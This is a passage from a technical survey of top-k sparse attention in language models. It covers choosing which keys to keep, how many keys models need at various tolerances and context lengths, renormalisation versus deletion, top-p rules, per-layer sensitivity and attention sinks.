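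The ranked set can also be worse than the best set by an arbitrarily large factor. To prove this, Mirzanejad changes the value at position 3 in the first example from 1 to 0.25 + δ, where δ is a small positive number. The dense output is then 2 + δ/5, and positions 3 and 4 give 2 + 2δ/7, so their error shrinks to zero as δ does. Ranking by individual effect still keeps positions 1 and 4, whose output stays at 3.071. The ranked pair's KL is about 9,000 times the best pair's at δ = 0.1 and 92 million times at δ = 0.001. This ratio grows because the best pair's error approaches zero, while the ranked pair's KL rises only from 0.0266 to 0.0283.

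Shi and Gu prove that finding the best set of keys is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses keys with equal weights and whole-number values, and the head keeps half of the keys. The error is zero exactly when the kept values have the same sum as the dropped ones, and deciding whether such a split exists is a well-known hard problem. Trying every set is possible only for small cases, because there are 10,626 ways to choose 4 keys from 24 but more than 10⁶⁰ ways to choose 32 from 1,024.

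### How often real heads have a better set

Mirzanejad tested two heads from the last ordinary softmax layer of each of three language models, restricting one head at a time on 30 long prompts per model. The head could keep four of the 24 positions with the most attention, and Mirzanejad tried all 10,626 possible sets. The rest of the model ran unchanged, so the KL measured the effect on the model's real next-token probabilities. The table compares the best of these sets with the four keys that had the largest individual effects on the same probabilities.

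| Model | Cases where KL could fall by at least 10% | Median possible fall | Median possible fall in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 55 of 60 | 93% | 0.00040 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 of 60 | 56% | 0.00019 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60 of 60 | 95% | 0.00247 |

The individual effects were exact, so errors in measuring importance can't explain the gap. In almost every case with room for improvement, there was at least one pair of keys for which the better one to keep depended on which other keys were kept. The ranking of keys by individual effect was nearly unrelated to their ranking once the other kept keys were fixed, with median rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.12.

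Other ways of choosing the 24 candidates gave similar results, with 86 to 99 per cent of cases having room for an improvement of at least 10 per cent. The value of k made more difference for Gemma. With two or three kept keys, only 49 of its 120 cases had that much room, and the median possible fall was 0.4 per cent.

These results concern ranking keys by individual effect, whereas the usual top-k rule ranks them by attention weight. A further test on SmolLM2, with k set to 2 or 3, compared the two rankings. Ranking by individual effect gave a lower KL than ranking by attention in 38 of 120 cases, the same KL in 34 and a higher KL in 48, so measuring each key's effect exactly was no better than using its attention weight. Ranking by attention also left room for an improvement of at least 10 per cent in 104 of the 120 cases.

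A much smaller search finds most of the available improvement. Mirzanejad's one-swap check, SwapCert, tries every exchange of one kept key for one dropped key, which makes 80 exchanges with 4 kept keys and 20 dropped ones. It reports the best exchange if that exchange lowers the KL by at least 10 per cent. Any improvement it reports is real, because the check has measured it, but finding none doesn't prove that the kept set is the best. The check detected 157 of the 164 cases in which the full search had found an improvement of that size. The best single swap typically achieved 97 per cent of the possible improvement in SmolLM2, 96 per cent in Gemma and 78 per cent in Qwen. Each trial requires running the later part of the model, so the check is useful for examining a selection rule but impractical as a replacement for one.

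### How much a better set is worth

The improvements in these experiments are large in relative terms but mostly small in absolute terms. For SmolLM2 and Gemma, the median reduction in KL was 0.0004 nats or less. KL here is the average extra loss on the next token when tokens are drawn from the dense model's probabilities. Mirzanejad also proves that the most probable token can't change if the KL is below half the square of its lead over the runner-up. A KL of 0.0004 therefore can't change the top token if its lead exceeds about 3 percentage points. Ranking by individual effect changed the top token in 4 of the 180 cases, and the best single swap restored it in all four.

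Shi and Gu found much less room for improvement when they measured the error in a head's output. In eight models, with k between 4 and 32, they compared the k highest-scoring keys with the best set of k keys they could find. The better set typically closed only 2 to 5 per cent of the distance between the top-k output and the dense output. The median ranged from zero in Qwen3-0.6B to 18 per cent in OLMo-2-1B, both at k = 4. The search covered the top k keys and a few others with large pulls, so it could have missed better sets. An exact solver found sets more than 1 per cent better in 46 of 939 further tests, but it fully solved only 159 of the 939.

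A set of keys can reduce the KL by 90 per cent while bringing the head's output as a whole only slightly closer to the dense one. This may be because the next-token probabilities depend mainly on a few directions in the output vector. The contributions of a few keys can cancel more easily in those directions than in all of the vector's many components, where they rarely can. KL also grows roughly with the square of a small error, so lowering the error by 5 per cent in every direction would lower the KL by about 10 per cent.

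Small improvements in single heads can add up across a model. Shi and Gu restricted every head to 8 keys, then swapped keys in each kept set to bring the head's output closer to the dense one. In seven models, keeping the highest-scoring keys had raised the loss by 0.11 to 0.58 nats, and the swaps recovered between 43 and 60 per cent of that increase. The swaps use the dense output as a target, which a sparse method is supposed to avoid computing. A learned scorer that used only queries and keys recovered at most 5 per cent of the gain from the swaps, which suggests that choosing better sets requires information about the values.

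At larger k, the dropped keys usually have very small weights, and ranking them one by one works better. Zhang and colleagues prove that removing the keys with the smallest individual effects is close to optimal when the removed keys have small weights and their effects on the output point in broadly the same direction, so that no group of them can cancel out. The direction condition held for 91 per cent of the queries they sampled in Llama-3.1-8B and in a long-context Mistral model, and for 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. They then drew groups of 20 low-attention keys and tried every way of removing 10 or 18 of them. Removing the keys with the smallest individual effects typically gave at most 1.16 times the smallest possible error, and never more than 1.82 times. Ranking by attention alone did almost as well, except in groups chosen because the two rankings disagreed.

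Evidence that value-aware scores improve whole models is mixed. In tests with 128,000 tokens of context and 5 per cent of the cache kept, Zhang and colleagues' method scored between 82.0 and 85.4 on the retrieval benchmark RULER, while SnapKV, which uses attention alone, scored between 76.7 and 79.6. Their method also squares the attention weights before summing them over several queries, so the values may not account for the whole gain. *KVCompose* tried weighting attention by the length of the value vectors and concluded that attention alone was reliable. Zhang and colleagues' method and KVCompose both evict tokens, so they must choose one set for all later queries, which is harder than choosing a new set for each query.

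Mirzanejad tested per-query selection with k = 128 and k = 256 on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The selection applied to all heads in the last three softmax layers while the model generated its answer. The table gives the average KL divergence from the dense model for three ways of choosing keys.

| Model | k | Attention weight | Individual effect on head output | Most recent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
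| SmolLM2-1.7B | 128 | 0.00111 | 0.00100 | 0.179 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 256 | 0.00068 | 0.00069 | 0.170 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 128 | 0.00068 | 0.00063 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256 | 0.00031 | 0.00028 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 128 | 0.00119 | 0.00113 | 0.259 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 256 | 0.00063 | 0.00061 | 0.245 |

The value-aware ranking clearly helped only Gemma, lowering its KL by 7 to 10 per cent. Keeping the most recent tokens instead of the highest-scoring ones made the KL at least 60 times as high. At k = 128, the two content-based rankings produced identical continuations of up to 24 tokens on all 90 prompts, although many of the SmolLM2 continuations were empty.

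When each query keeps hundreds of keys, keeping those with the highest attention scores works nearly as well as the value-aware alternatives, at least in these late layers. No one has found the true best set at that size, but the possible gain is limited because the error is already small. In two models that Shi and Gu followed up to k = 256, the distance between the top-k and dense outputs fell to about a tenth of its value at k = 8.

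The choice of keys matters more when each query keeps only a few, and a failure under top-k is then weaker evidence about the model. If predictions get worse at k = 8, eight keys per head may still be enough, since a different eight might have preserved much more. The best set may also include keys that don't carry the head's information. In the four-key example, position 3 belongs to the best pair because it offsets the pull of position 4, even though removing position 3 alone has the smallest effect of any single removal.

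## How many keys a model needs to behave as before

The number of keys a model needs depends on how closely it has to match its dense version. The strictest standard compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, usually by KL divergence. A looser standard compares their average loss on real text, which depends only on the probability each model assigned to the token that came next. The loosest compares their scores on a task, such as the share of questions answered correctly.

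### How divergence, loss and accuracy come apart

Suppose the dense model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each, and the restricted model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.22 nats, which is a large shift. But if the first word is right in 66 per cent of such cases, the two models have the same average loss, because the restricted model's lower loss on those cases offsets its higher loss on the rest. KL measures the average rise in loss on text that follows the dense model's own probabilities. Real text doesn't follow them exactly, so the loss can stay level or fall even when the probabilities change.

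Accuracy can stay the same even when the model's output probabilities change. If the dense model gives the right answer to a two-way question a probability of 0.9 and the restricted model gives it 0.6, both models choose it, so accuracy is unchanged. But the KL divergence is 0.23 nats, and the loss on the right answer has risen from 0.11 to 0.51.

A small enough KL does rule out a change in the most probable token. The limit, already mentioned, is m²/2, where m is the dense model's margin, its top token's lead over the runner-up. Mirzanejad's proof has three steps:

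1. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities add up to at most √(2 KL). If the KL is below m²/2, they add up to less than m.
2. For another token to draw level, the top token's probability must fall and the other's must rise, by a combined amount of at least m.
3. These two changes are part of a total that is less than m, so no other token can catch up.

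If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the margin is 0.2, and a KL below 0.02 guarantees that the top token stays the same. For a margin of 0.02, the KL must be below 0.0002. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It held in 152 of Mirzanejad's 180 tests with four keys in a single head, and the top token changed in four of the other 28.

For longer answers, the divergences at each step add up along the text that the dense model would generate. The probability of any outcome, such as a correct answer, can change by at most the square root of half the total. At 0.001 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a total divergence of 0.2 nats, so the probability could change by up to 32 percentage points. A small divergence per token therefore guarantees little about a long answer. In practice, the text often stays the same. In Mirzanejad's test with 128 keys per query,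 86 of 90 short continuations matched the dense model's, although many ended before reaching an answer.

### The effective attention set size

Mudarisov and colleagues define the effective attention set size as the smallest k, shared by the whole model, that keeps the average loss within a chosen tolerance of the dense loss. They measured it for nine models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, using 50 passages of 1,024 tokens from each of OpenWebText (web pages) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles). They deleted all but the k highest-scoring keys for every query in every head and layer.

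| Model | Web, 1% | Web, 5% | Web, 10% | Wikipedia, 1% | Wikipedia, 5% | Wikipedia, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99 | 39 | 24 | 108 | 42 | 26 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61 | 33 | 21 | 63 | 31 | 21 |
| Gemma-7B | 283 | 226 | 206 | 253 | 195 | 173 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | 12 | 7 | – | 12 | 7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 191 | 85 | 59 | 234 | 101 | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61 | 18 | 10 | 65 | 19 | 10 |
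| Llama-3-8B | 60 | 16 | 10 | 71 | 20 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 | 14 | 10 | 51 | 16 | 10 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 105 | 32 | 16 | 119 | 40 | 22 |

At a tolerance of 5 per cent, seven of the nine models need between 12 and 42 keys, or 1 to 4 per cent of the text. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how many keys a model needs. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B need almost the same number, while Gemma-7B needs about 19 times as many as Gemma-2-9B on web text.

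A 5 per cent tolerance is fairly loose. For a model with a dense loss of 3 nats, it allows a rise of 0.15 nats, or a typical fall of 14 per cent in the probability of the right token. Tightening the tolerance to 1 per cent nearly quadruples the number of keys Llama-3-8B needs on web text, from 16 to 60, but raises the number for Gemma-7B by only a quarter.

These figures are estimates. The search tried powers of two and then narrowed down the crossing point, but the loss doesn't always fall as k rises, so an untested smaller value might also pass. Some layers and heads are also far more sensitive than others, and a single limit for the whole model has to be high enough for the most sensitive ones, so most heads could probably work with fewer keys.

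Ranking keys by the length of their weighted value vectors, instead of by attention weight alone, made a clear difference only for Llama-2-7B. At 5 per cent on web text, the model needed 60 keys rather than 85.

As a control, Mudarisov and colleagues kept random sets of keys, which raised the loss far more than keeping the same number of highest-weighted keys. The comparison is less informative than it looks because the control both reads the wrong positions and shrinks the head's output. A random 16 of 1,024 keys hold only about 1.6 per cent of the attention mass on average, so without renormalisation the output nearly vanishes.

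The team also tested whether the kept keys form a distinct group by comparing their weighted value vectors with those of the other keys. Sets chosen by attention were more distinct than random sets, but being distinct did not indicate that a set was enough for the model to behave as before. Greater separation often came with a larger increase in loss, and for several models this relationship reversed when sets of four or fewer keys were excluded.

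### More context, more keys

Mudarisov and colleagues measured how the number of keys needed grows with context length. They gave three models between 256 and 2,048 tokens of context and scored the same final 128 tokens each time. The table shows how many keys the models needed on web text at a 5 per cent tolerance.

| Model | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10 | 17 | 32 | 57 |
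| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 | 31 | 43 | 78 |
| Gemma-7B | 76 | 150 | 280 | 504 |

On both text collections, when the context became eight times longer, the number of keys each query needed grew only 4.1 to 6.6 times, so each query needed a smaller share of the context. For Llama-3-8B on web text, that share fell from 3.9 to 2.8 per cent.

At 1,024 tokens, Llama-3-8B needs 32 keys here but only 16 in the earlier table, mainly because the earlier measurement averaged over every position in the passage. Positions near the start have few keys to attend to, so keeping only the top k removes few or none of them. Including these positions in the average makes the required k look smaller than it is for a query with a full context.

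Longer context also lowered the dense models' loss, by about 0.3 nats between 256 and 2,048 tokens, so a tolerance of 5 per cent allowed a smaller absolute rise in loss. This explains little of the growth in the number of keys needed. With the permitted rise held at its 256-token value, the number Llama-3-8B needed still grew from 10 to 54.

Four text lengths aren't enough to show how the number of keys needed grows in much longer texts. At a 5 per cent tolerance, Llama-3-8B needed 10, 18, 34 and 66 keys on Wikipedia text, which fit the straight line 2 + L/32 exactly, where L is the number of tokens. If that line continued, the share of keys needed would keep falling slightly and level off at about 3 per cent. At a 1 per cent tolerance, the model needed 24, 57, 121 and 241 keys, so the share rose from 9 to 12 per cent. Whether a longer text needs a smaller share of its keys can therefore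 depend on the tolerance.

### One fact and more background

Longer natural text contains both more useful information and more distractions. To separate the two, Mudarisov and colleagues used BABILong, a test that hides simple facts in unrelated background text. The model had to choose the answer from six rooms. They kept the supporting fact the same and increased the background from zero to about 4,000 tokens. The table shows the k needed to keep the average loss on the answer within 0.10 nats of the dense model's loss with the same background. "Over 256" means that no tested value up to 256 was enough.

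| Background | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 1,000 tokens | 64 | 16 | 128 | 256 |
| 2,000 tokens | 256 | 32 | 256 | over 256 |
| 4,000 tokens | over 256 | 64 | 316 | 760 |

The dense models' accuracy also fell by 10 to 23 percentage points as the background grew. With 4,000 tokens of background, the restricted model therefore has to match a less accurate dense model, so a small k doesn't mean that it answers well.

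Choosing keys by position alone worked poorly. When each query kept only the first token and the most recent ones, Qwen-2.5-7B failed to meet the tolerance at any tested k up to 256, with or without background. Without background, Mistral-7B met it with 32 keys, compared with 8 when attention scores determined which keys to keep. With 2,000 or 4,000 tokens of background, Mistral-7B failed to meet it.

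Adding background text pushes the supporting fact down the attention rankings. When the background grew from zero to 4,000 tokens, the number of other tokens ranked above a token of the fact rose about 50-fold on average. The fact's share of attention fell by more than half. Each other token became less likely to outrank the fact, but there were many more of them. In Llama-3-8B, that probability fell from 0.44 to 0.17, while the number of other tokens grew about 110-fold.

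A simple model describes the competition. Suppose K keys are useful, the text has L keys in all, and each of the others has a probability p of scoring higher than the weakest useful key. To keep every useful key, the head must also keep all the competitors above the weakest one, so the expected requirement is

K + (L − K)p

With K = 8 and p = 0.02, the head needs on average 8 + 992 × 0.02, or about 28 keys, at 1,000 tokens, and about 88 at 4,000. That is about three times as many keys for the same useful information. If competitors score independently, keeping all eight useful keys in 95 per cent of cases takes about 35 keys at 1,000 tokens and 103 at 4,000.

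The required k grows more slowly if p falls as the text gets longer. If p halved to 0.01 at 4,000 tokens, the average k required would be 48. A fixed k is enough at every length only if p falls at least as fast as the number of competitors grows. The measured probabilities can't directly replace p, because they average over all the fact's tokens, while p concerns the weakest one.

### What rescaling changes

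Besides competition, deletion could also explain the growth, because it shrinks a head's output as more of the head's attention mass falls outside the kept set. Mudarisov and colleagues repeated some of the measurements with renormalisation. The table's figures for web text use a 5 per cent tolerance, and those for the room questions compare no background with 4,000 tokens of background.

| Model | Web text, deletion | Web text, renormalisation | Questions, deletion | Questions, renormalisation |
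|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 | 32 to 64 | 16 to 16 |
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 7 | 64 to 760 | 32 to 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 8 | 8 to over 256 | 8 to 16 |

On web text, Gemma-7B needs 226 keys to behave as before when the other keys are simply deleted, but only 7 when the remaining weights are also renormalised. The model therefore needed most of the 226 to keep its heads' outputs at the right size, rather than for information that only they carried. In the extreme case where all of a head's values are identical, renormalisation reproduces its output exactly. If such a head has 1,000 equally weighted keys, one is enough with renormalisation, but without it, 900 are needed to preserve 90 per cent of the output.

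Renormalisation also removes most of the increase in keys needed when background text is added. Gemma-7B needs 32 keys with or without the extra 4,000 tokens, even though its average head keeps far less of the supporting fact among its top 64 keys when they are present. Much of the increase under deletion therefore seems to come from lost attention mass rather than from losing the fact itself. The heads that matter for the answer may still rank the fact highly when the average head doesn't.

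The result depends on the tolerance, however. When the answer loss is allowed to rise by 0.20 nats, Gemma-7B's requirement under renormalisation grows from 8 keys to 32. Renormalisation doesn't always help. When keys in Mistral-7B were ranked by the length of their weighted values, the requirement on web text at a 10 per cent tolerance rose from 9 to 11. The effective attention set size therefore depends on the model, the text and the way keys are removed, and it can't be read as the number of tokens that a model "uses".

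### Benchmark scores with few keys

Models often score as well on tasks with very few keys per query. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* tested Llama models on mostly multiple-choice benchmarks with about 1,000 tokens per question. With 10 to 15 keys per query, the models matched their full-attention scores. Llama-3-8B needed 60 keys to stay within 1 per cent of its full-attention loss on web text. Accuracy is a looser standard than loss, and the benchmark tests also renormalised the attention weights of the kept keys.

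On longer tasks, keeping 2 per cent of the context was generally enough for 95 per cent of the dense model's performance. This held for RULER, a set of synthetic tests of long-context abilities, and for AlpacaEval, in which another model judges written answers. In a test with a million tokens, a model found a hidden "needle" sentence every time with k = 10. In these tests, k limits only how much of the original context each query can attend to, and each query can also attend to all the tokens the model has generated so far.

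Raising k did not always raise the score. On RULER with 131,072 tokens, the dense model scored 75.2. The restricted model scored 73.6 with 128 keys, 63.6 with 512, 58.5 with 8,192 and 73.4 with 16,384. So even if one value of k passes a 95 per cent threshold, a larger value may fail it.

In *Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention*, Xiu, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied top-k to two models as the models generated answers. The restricted models matched or outscored full attention on long-context benchmarks. A model that scores higher than its dense version must be giving some different answers, so a high score isn't evidence that it behaves like the dense model.

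Removing weak keys could improve an answer by reducing noise. *Beyond Sparse Weights* analyses a head in which one key holds the information the task needs and the rest hold noise. Suppose the useful key's score has an exponential of 100, and those of 10,000 other keys average 1. The useful key gets 1 per cent of the attention. If the head keeps that key and nine others with exponentials of 20, the useful key's share rises to 36 per cent after renormalisation. This moves the output towards the useful value, which helps a retrieval task but harms a task that needs the average of all the keys. A simulation showed both the benefit and the harm, but top-k and dense attention were statistically indistinguishable on real retrieval and aggregation tasks, so the explanation remains unproven for trained models.

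### Tasks that need many positions

The share of the context that a model needs varies greatly between tasks. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* measured the share needed to reach 95 per cent of dense attention's performance on RULER, along with attention entropy, a measure of how widely a query spreads its attention.

| Task | Share of keys needed | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
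| Finding one needle | 0.001% | 1.93 |
| Following chains of variables | 0.11% | 2.11 |
| Answering questions | 0.23% | 2.27 |
| Finding several needles | 0.27% | 2.33 |
| Counting words | 8.87% | 2.68 |

In a context of 128,000 tokens, these shares correspond to about one key for finding a needle and more than 11,000 for counting words. Tasks that need a larger share also have higher entropy, but entropy rises only gradually while the share grows almost 9,000-fold. *MagicPIG* (2024) likewise found that top-k attention preserved accuracy on needle tests but severely reduced it on tasks that involve identifying the most common words. In its measurements, even the top 20 per cent of tokens held only 70 to 80 per cent of the attention mass.

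*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering six sparse methods on nine tasks, with models of 4 to 72 billion parameters and up to 128,000 tokens of context. The methods select columns, blocks or pages of the attention matrix rather than the exact top k keys, so their failures may partly reflect coarse selection. With a twentieth of the usual attention budget, models lost little accuracy on questions about a single passage. On tasks with several questions about different facts, they lost substantial accuracy at a fifth to a tenth of the budget. On tasks that required combining information from the whole text or following a chain of facts, some methods already lost accuracy at a half to a third.

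Nawrot and colleagues also found that models need a smaller share of the tokens in longer texts. With a budget of a twentieth of the tokens, the average relative loss of performance was about 33 per cent at 16,000 tokens, 26 per cent at 32,000 and 20 per cent at 64,000. Keeping the loss near 20 per cent took roughly 1,600, 2,100 and 3,200 tokens at those lengths. The required budget doubled while the text became four times as long, slower growth than Mudarisov and colleagues measured for average loss in much shorter texts.

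Some tasks, such as counting, can't work with a small k. Suppose a head gives the same score to each of 100 visible tokens, and the value is 1 for a target word and 0 for any other word. Every weight is then 0.01, so the dense output is the proportion of target words, or 0.37 if there are 37 of them.

With k = 10 and ties going to earlier positions, the head attends only to the first ten tokens. If three of those are target words, the output is 0.3 with renormalisation and 0.03 without it. The output is the same whatever the other 90 tokens are, so the true proportion could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.93, and no later adjustment to the output can recover it. Even with k = 90, the true proportion could vary by 10 percentage points depending on the ten dropped tokens.

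Small differences in score can make the error worse, because they make the highest-scoring keys a biased sample. If target words score very slightly higher than other words, the dense output hardly changes, but all ten kept keys are target words and the renormalised output is 1.

A random sample of ten tokens would do better here. One sample's average would typically be off by about 15 percentage points, but the errors would cancel out over many samples. With 50 tokens, the typical error would fall to 5 points. *Stratified Sparse Attention* (2026) describes methods that build on this idea by weighting each sampled token by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that tokens less likely to be chosen count for more. Random sampling can therefore beat top-k when a head's weights are nearly equal, while top-k does better when a few keys hold most of the attention.

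The limit applies to one head in one layer. A model with k = 10 could still compute the exact proportion in two layers if ten positions each averaged a different group of ten tokens and a later head averaged the ten results. But a model trained with dense attention can compute the proportion in one layer, so it may never have learned the two-layer method.

### Keeping a fixed share of attention instead

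*Twilight* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines top-p attention as keeping the smallest set of keys whose attention weights add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the counting head would keep 90 of its 100 keys, while a head with 95 per cent of its attention on one word would keep only that word. A fixed k keeps too few keys for the first head and too many for the second. Top-p also limits the discarded attention to 1 − p for each query, which limits the error in the head's output.

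A high retained mass can be misleading when a row contains an attention sink. *SpargeAttention2* compares a flat row, in which ten keys each have a weight of 0.1, with a row in which a sink has 0.6 and the next two keys have 0.2 and 0.1. In the table, seven more keys share the remaining 0.1.

| Rule | Flat row: keys kept | Flat row: mass kept | Sink row: keys kept | Sink row: mass kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
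| Top-k, k = 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Keys chosen by either rule | 6 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.8 |

In the sink row, top-p keeps only the sink. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head outputs zero even though it keeps 60 per cent of its attention mass. Top-k keeps both the sink and the most heavily weighted key that has some content.

*SpargeAttention2* compared top-k and top-p on attention patterns from a video generator. Both rules selected blocks and kept the same total number of weights. On a nearly flat pattern, the relative output error was 0.42 with top-k and 0.37 with top-p. On a highly concentrated one, it was 0.17 with top-k and 0.22 with top-p. Keeping every block that either rule chose gave an error close to the lower of the two in both cases.

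The evidence from language models is mixed. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) compared the two rules in a model converted to sparse attention with brief training. On RULER with 64,000 tokens, the model scored 70.5 with top-k, 85.5 with top-p and 86.2 with full attention. Top-p may have scored higher than top-k partly because it can use more keys on harder inputs. Top-k lowered the score for finding the most frequent words from 84.0 to 62.0, as expected from the counting head, but the score for finding a needle among many similar ones fell further, from 99.7 to 50.7. At 32,000 tokens, the needle score still fell to 65.5, while both word-counting scores stayed within a point of full attention.

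Nawrot and colleagues found no such advantage for a threshold on attention mass. During prompt processing, FlexPrefill, which sets a threshold for each head, did no better than a similar method with a uniform budget, and sometimes did worse. They suggest that attention sinks are the likely cause, because a threshold captures the tokens with the most attention but can miss information spread thinly over the rest.

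## Which layers and heads the restriction changes most

In most layers, a few hundred keys receive nearly all the attention, and restricting any one of these layers barely changes the loss. A few heads behave very differently, most clearly in the first layer (layer 0).

### Spread, size and effect

Three properties of a head are easy to confuse: how widely it spreads its attention, how much it adds to the residual stream, and how much the model's predictions depend on what it adds.

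Attention entropy measures the spread:

H = −Σᵢ aᵢ ln aᵢ

The entropy H of an attention row is zero when one key has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n keys share the weight equally. For a row with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28 and the maximum is 1.39. Exp(H) gives the equivalent number of equally weighted keys, here about 3.6. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, divide the entropy by ln n so it runs from 0 to 1 for texts of any length.

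Entropy doesn't determine how many keys a head needs. Suppose one key has a weight of 0.9 and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy is 1.02 nats, the same as for about 2.8 equally weighted keys, but the head needs 901 keys to keep 99 per cent of the attention mass.

Head activity is the length of the vector that a head adds to the residual stream at a given position. It depends on the attention weights, the values and the head's output matrix. A head that averages similar values over the whole text has high entropy and can be very active. If a head gives nearly all its attention to a sink with a small value vector, both its entropy and its activity are low. A head is dormant on a given input if it has almost no activity there.

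An active head may still have little effect on predictions, because later layers may not use what it adds or another head may add the same information. To measure a head's effect, researchers have to intervene on the head or estimate the effect from gradients. Mudarisov and colleagues multiplied the discarded part of each head's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, which estimates how much discarding that part would change the loss. They used this estimate to predict the k that a model would need, with a rule fitted to three other models. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.7, compared with 3.4 for a rule that used only k. The test covered only four models, with 20 documents for each.

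### The first layer and the later ones

Attention is most spread out in the first layer. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* measured the entropy of the last token's attention in 50 texts of 1,000 tokens, for which the maximum possible entropy is 6.9. Entropy was low in every layer and fell sharply after the first. The paper also counted how many keys each head in Llama-3-8B needed to reach 75 per cent of its attention mass in texts of 4,000 tokens. Most heads needed few keys, especially in deeper layers, and attention was again least concentrated in the first layer.

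In three small models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, Chen and colleagues found that attention entropy drops sharply in the early layers, rises and then declines through the middle, and rises again near the end before a final drop. The pattern was similar across 11 tasks. They also trained a model with 573 million parameters. Throughout training, every head in its first layer had a normalised entropy close to 1, meaning that it gave nearly equal weight to all positions. In such a layer, tiny differences in score decide which keys a top-k rule keeps.

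*Kascade* (Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast between the first layer and the rest in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, with contexts averaging 2,300 tokens, the top 256 keys received 95 per cent of the attention mass in almost every layer and head. The exception was layer 0, where attention was spread much more evenly across keys.

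They then tested how many keys the model needed to answer such questions. They computed every score first so that each query kept its true top keys. Layer 0 stayed dense, so the result applies only to later layers. The paper's text states that 2.5 per cent of the keys were enough to match the accuracy of full attention, but the plot's caption gives 5 per cent.

A first layer with flat attention may not need a large k. In the multiple-choice tests in *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*, 10 to 15 keys per query were enough to match full attention, with the same limit in the first layer as in the others. In the same paper, with the total number of keys fixed, increasing k steadily from the first layer to the last gave better scores on RULER than using the same k in every layer. If entropy alone determined how many keys a layer needs, giving the first layer the fewest keys should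 have lowered the scores.

This result is also surprising because later layers often have less effect. Deshmukh and colleagues scored each attention layer by how much it changed the direction of the vectors passing through it. Layer 0 had the highest score, and the scores dropped sharply in deeper layers. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced whole layers with their best linear approximations, one at a time. In a 32-layer model, this made little difference for 14 of the layers. They argue that later layers have less effect because the residual stream grows, which makes each new addition relatively small.

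A layer with little effect should tolerate a small k, so these findings would suggest giving later layers fewer keys. But the findings come from different models and concern whole layers rather than the choice of keys within a layer. None of these studies measured the smallest k that suffices in each layer.

### Restricting one layer or one head at a time

Mudarisov and colleagues came closest to such a measurement. They applied top-k by deletion to one layer at a time and left the others dense. For each layer, they averaged the relative rise in loss over 50 web texts of 1,024 tokens.

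| Model | Keys kept per query | Largest rise in loss from one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 128 | 70.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 | 1.86% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 0.33% |

In Gemma-7B, layer 0 was the most sensitive. The team then tested every head in each model's two most sensitive layers. Restricting head 12 of Gemma's layer 0 to 128 keys raised the loss by 62.1 per cent, even though every other head in the model still had full attention.

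The head tests used only 20 of the 50 texts, so the averages of 62.1 for head 12 and 70.9 for the layer cover different samples. Their ratio therefore doesn't show that head 12 causes 88 per cent of the layer's damage. The effects of restricting heads separately also don't generally add up to the effect of restricting them together. If two heads supply the same information, restricting either one may do nothing, while restricting both does serious harm. The errors from two heads may also partly cancel, so that restricting both does less harm than the separate results suggest.

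The models can't be compared directly either, because each had a different k. Gemma's loss rose far more than Mistral's even though its heads kept 16 times as many keys, so the difference in k doesn't explain the contrast. But we can't tell from the table how much more sensitive Gemma would be at the same k.

When every layer kept only 16 keys per query in Qwen, or 8 in Mistral, the loss rose by more than 10 per cent. Restricting any single layer in either model raised the loss far less, so the damage must have built up over many layers. In Gemma, restricting one layer was enough to raise the loss severely.

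Gemma's result is probably due more to the size of the head's output than to missing information. With renormalisation, the whole model needed only 7 keys instead of 226, and layer 0 was also limited to 7. So layer 0 can work with very few keys if the remaining weights still sum to one. This is an inference, because the team didn't repeat the one-layer and one-head tests with renormalisation or report the values in head 12.

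### Attention sinks and dormant heads

Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how this happens in the Llama and Qwen families:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies a fixed linear transformation to its vector. This moves the vector towards a particular direction.
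2. An early feed-forward layer responds strongly to that direction and writes extremely large numbers into a few components of the vector. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second layer. In the seven models tested, at least 98 per cent of the vocabulary triggered the response when placed first.
3. Each later layer rescales its input vectors to a standard length before computing attention. A few components now dominate the first token's vector, so rescaling shrinks all the others almost to zero. The result is nearly the same vector for any first token.
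4. The token's key is therefore nearly constant too. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this fixed key better than they match other keys, so the first token gets a much higher score than the rest.

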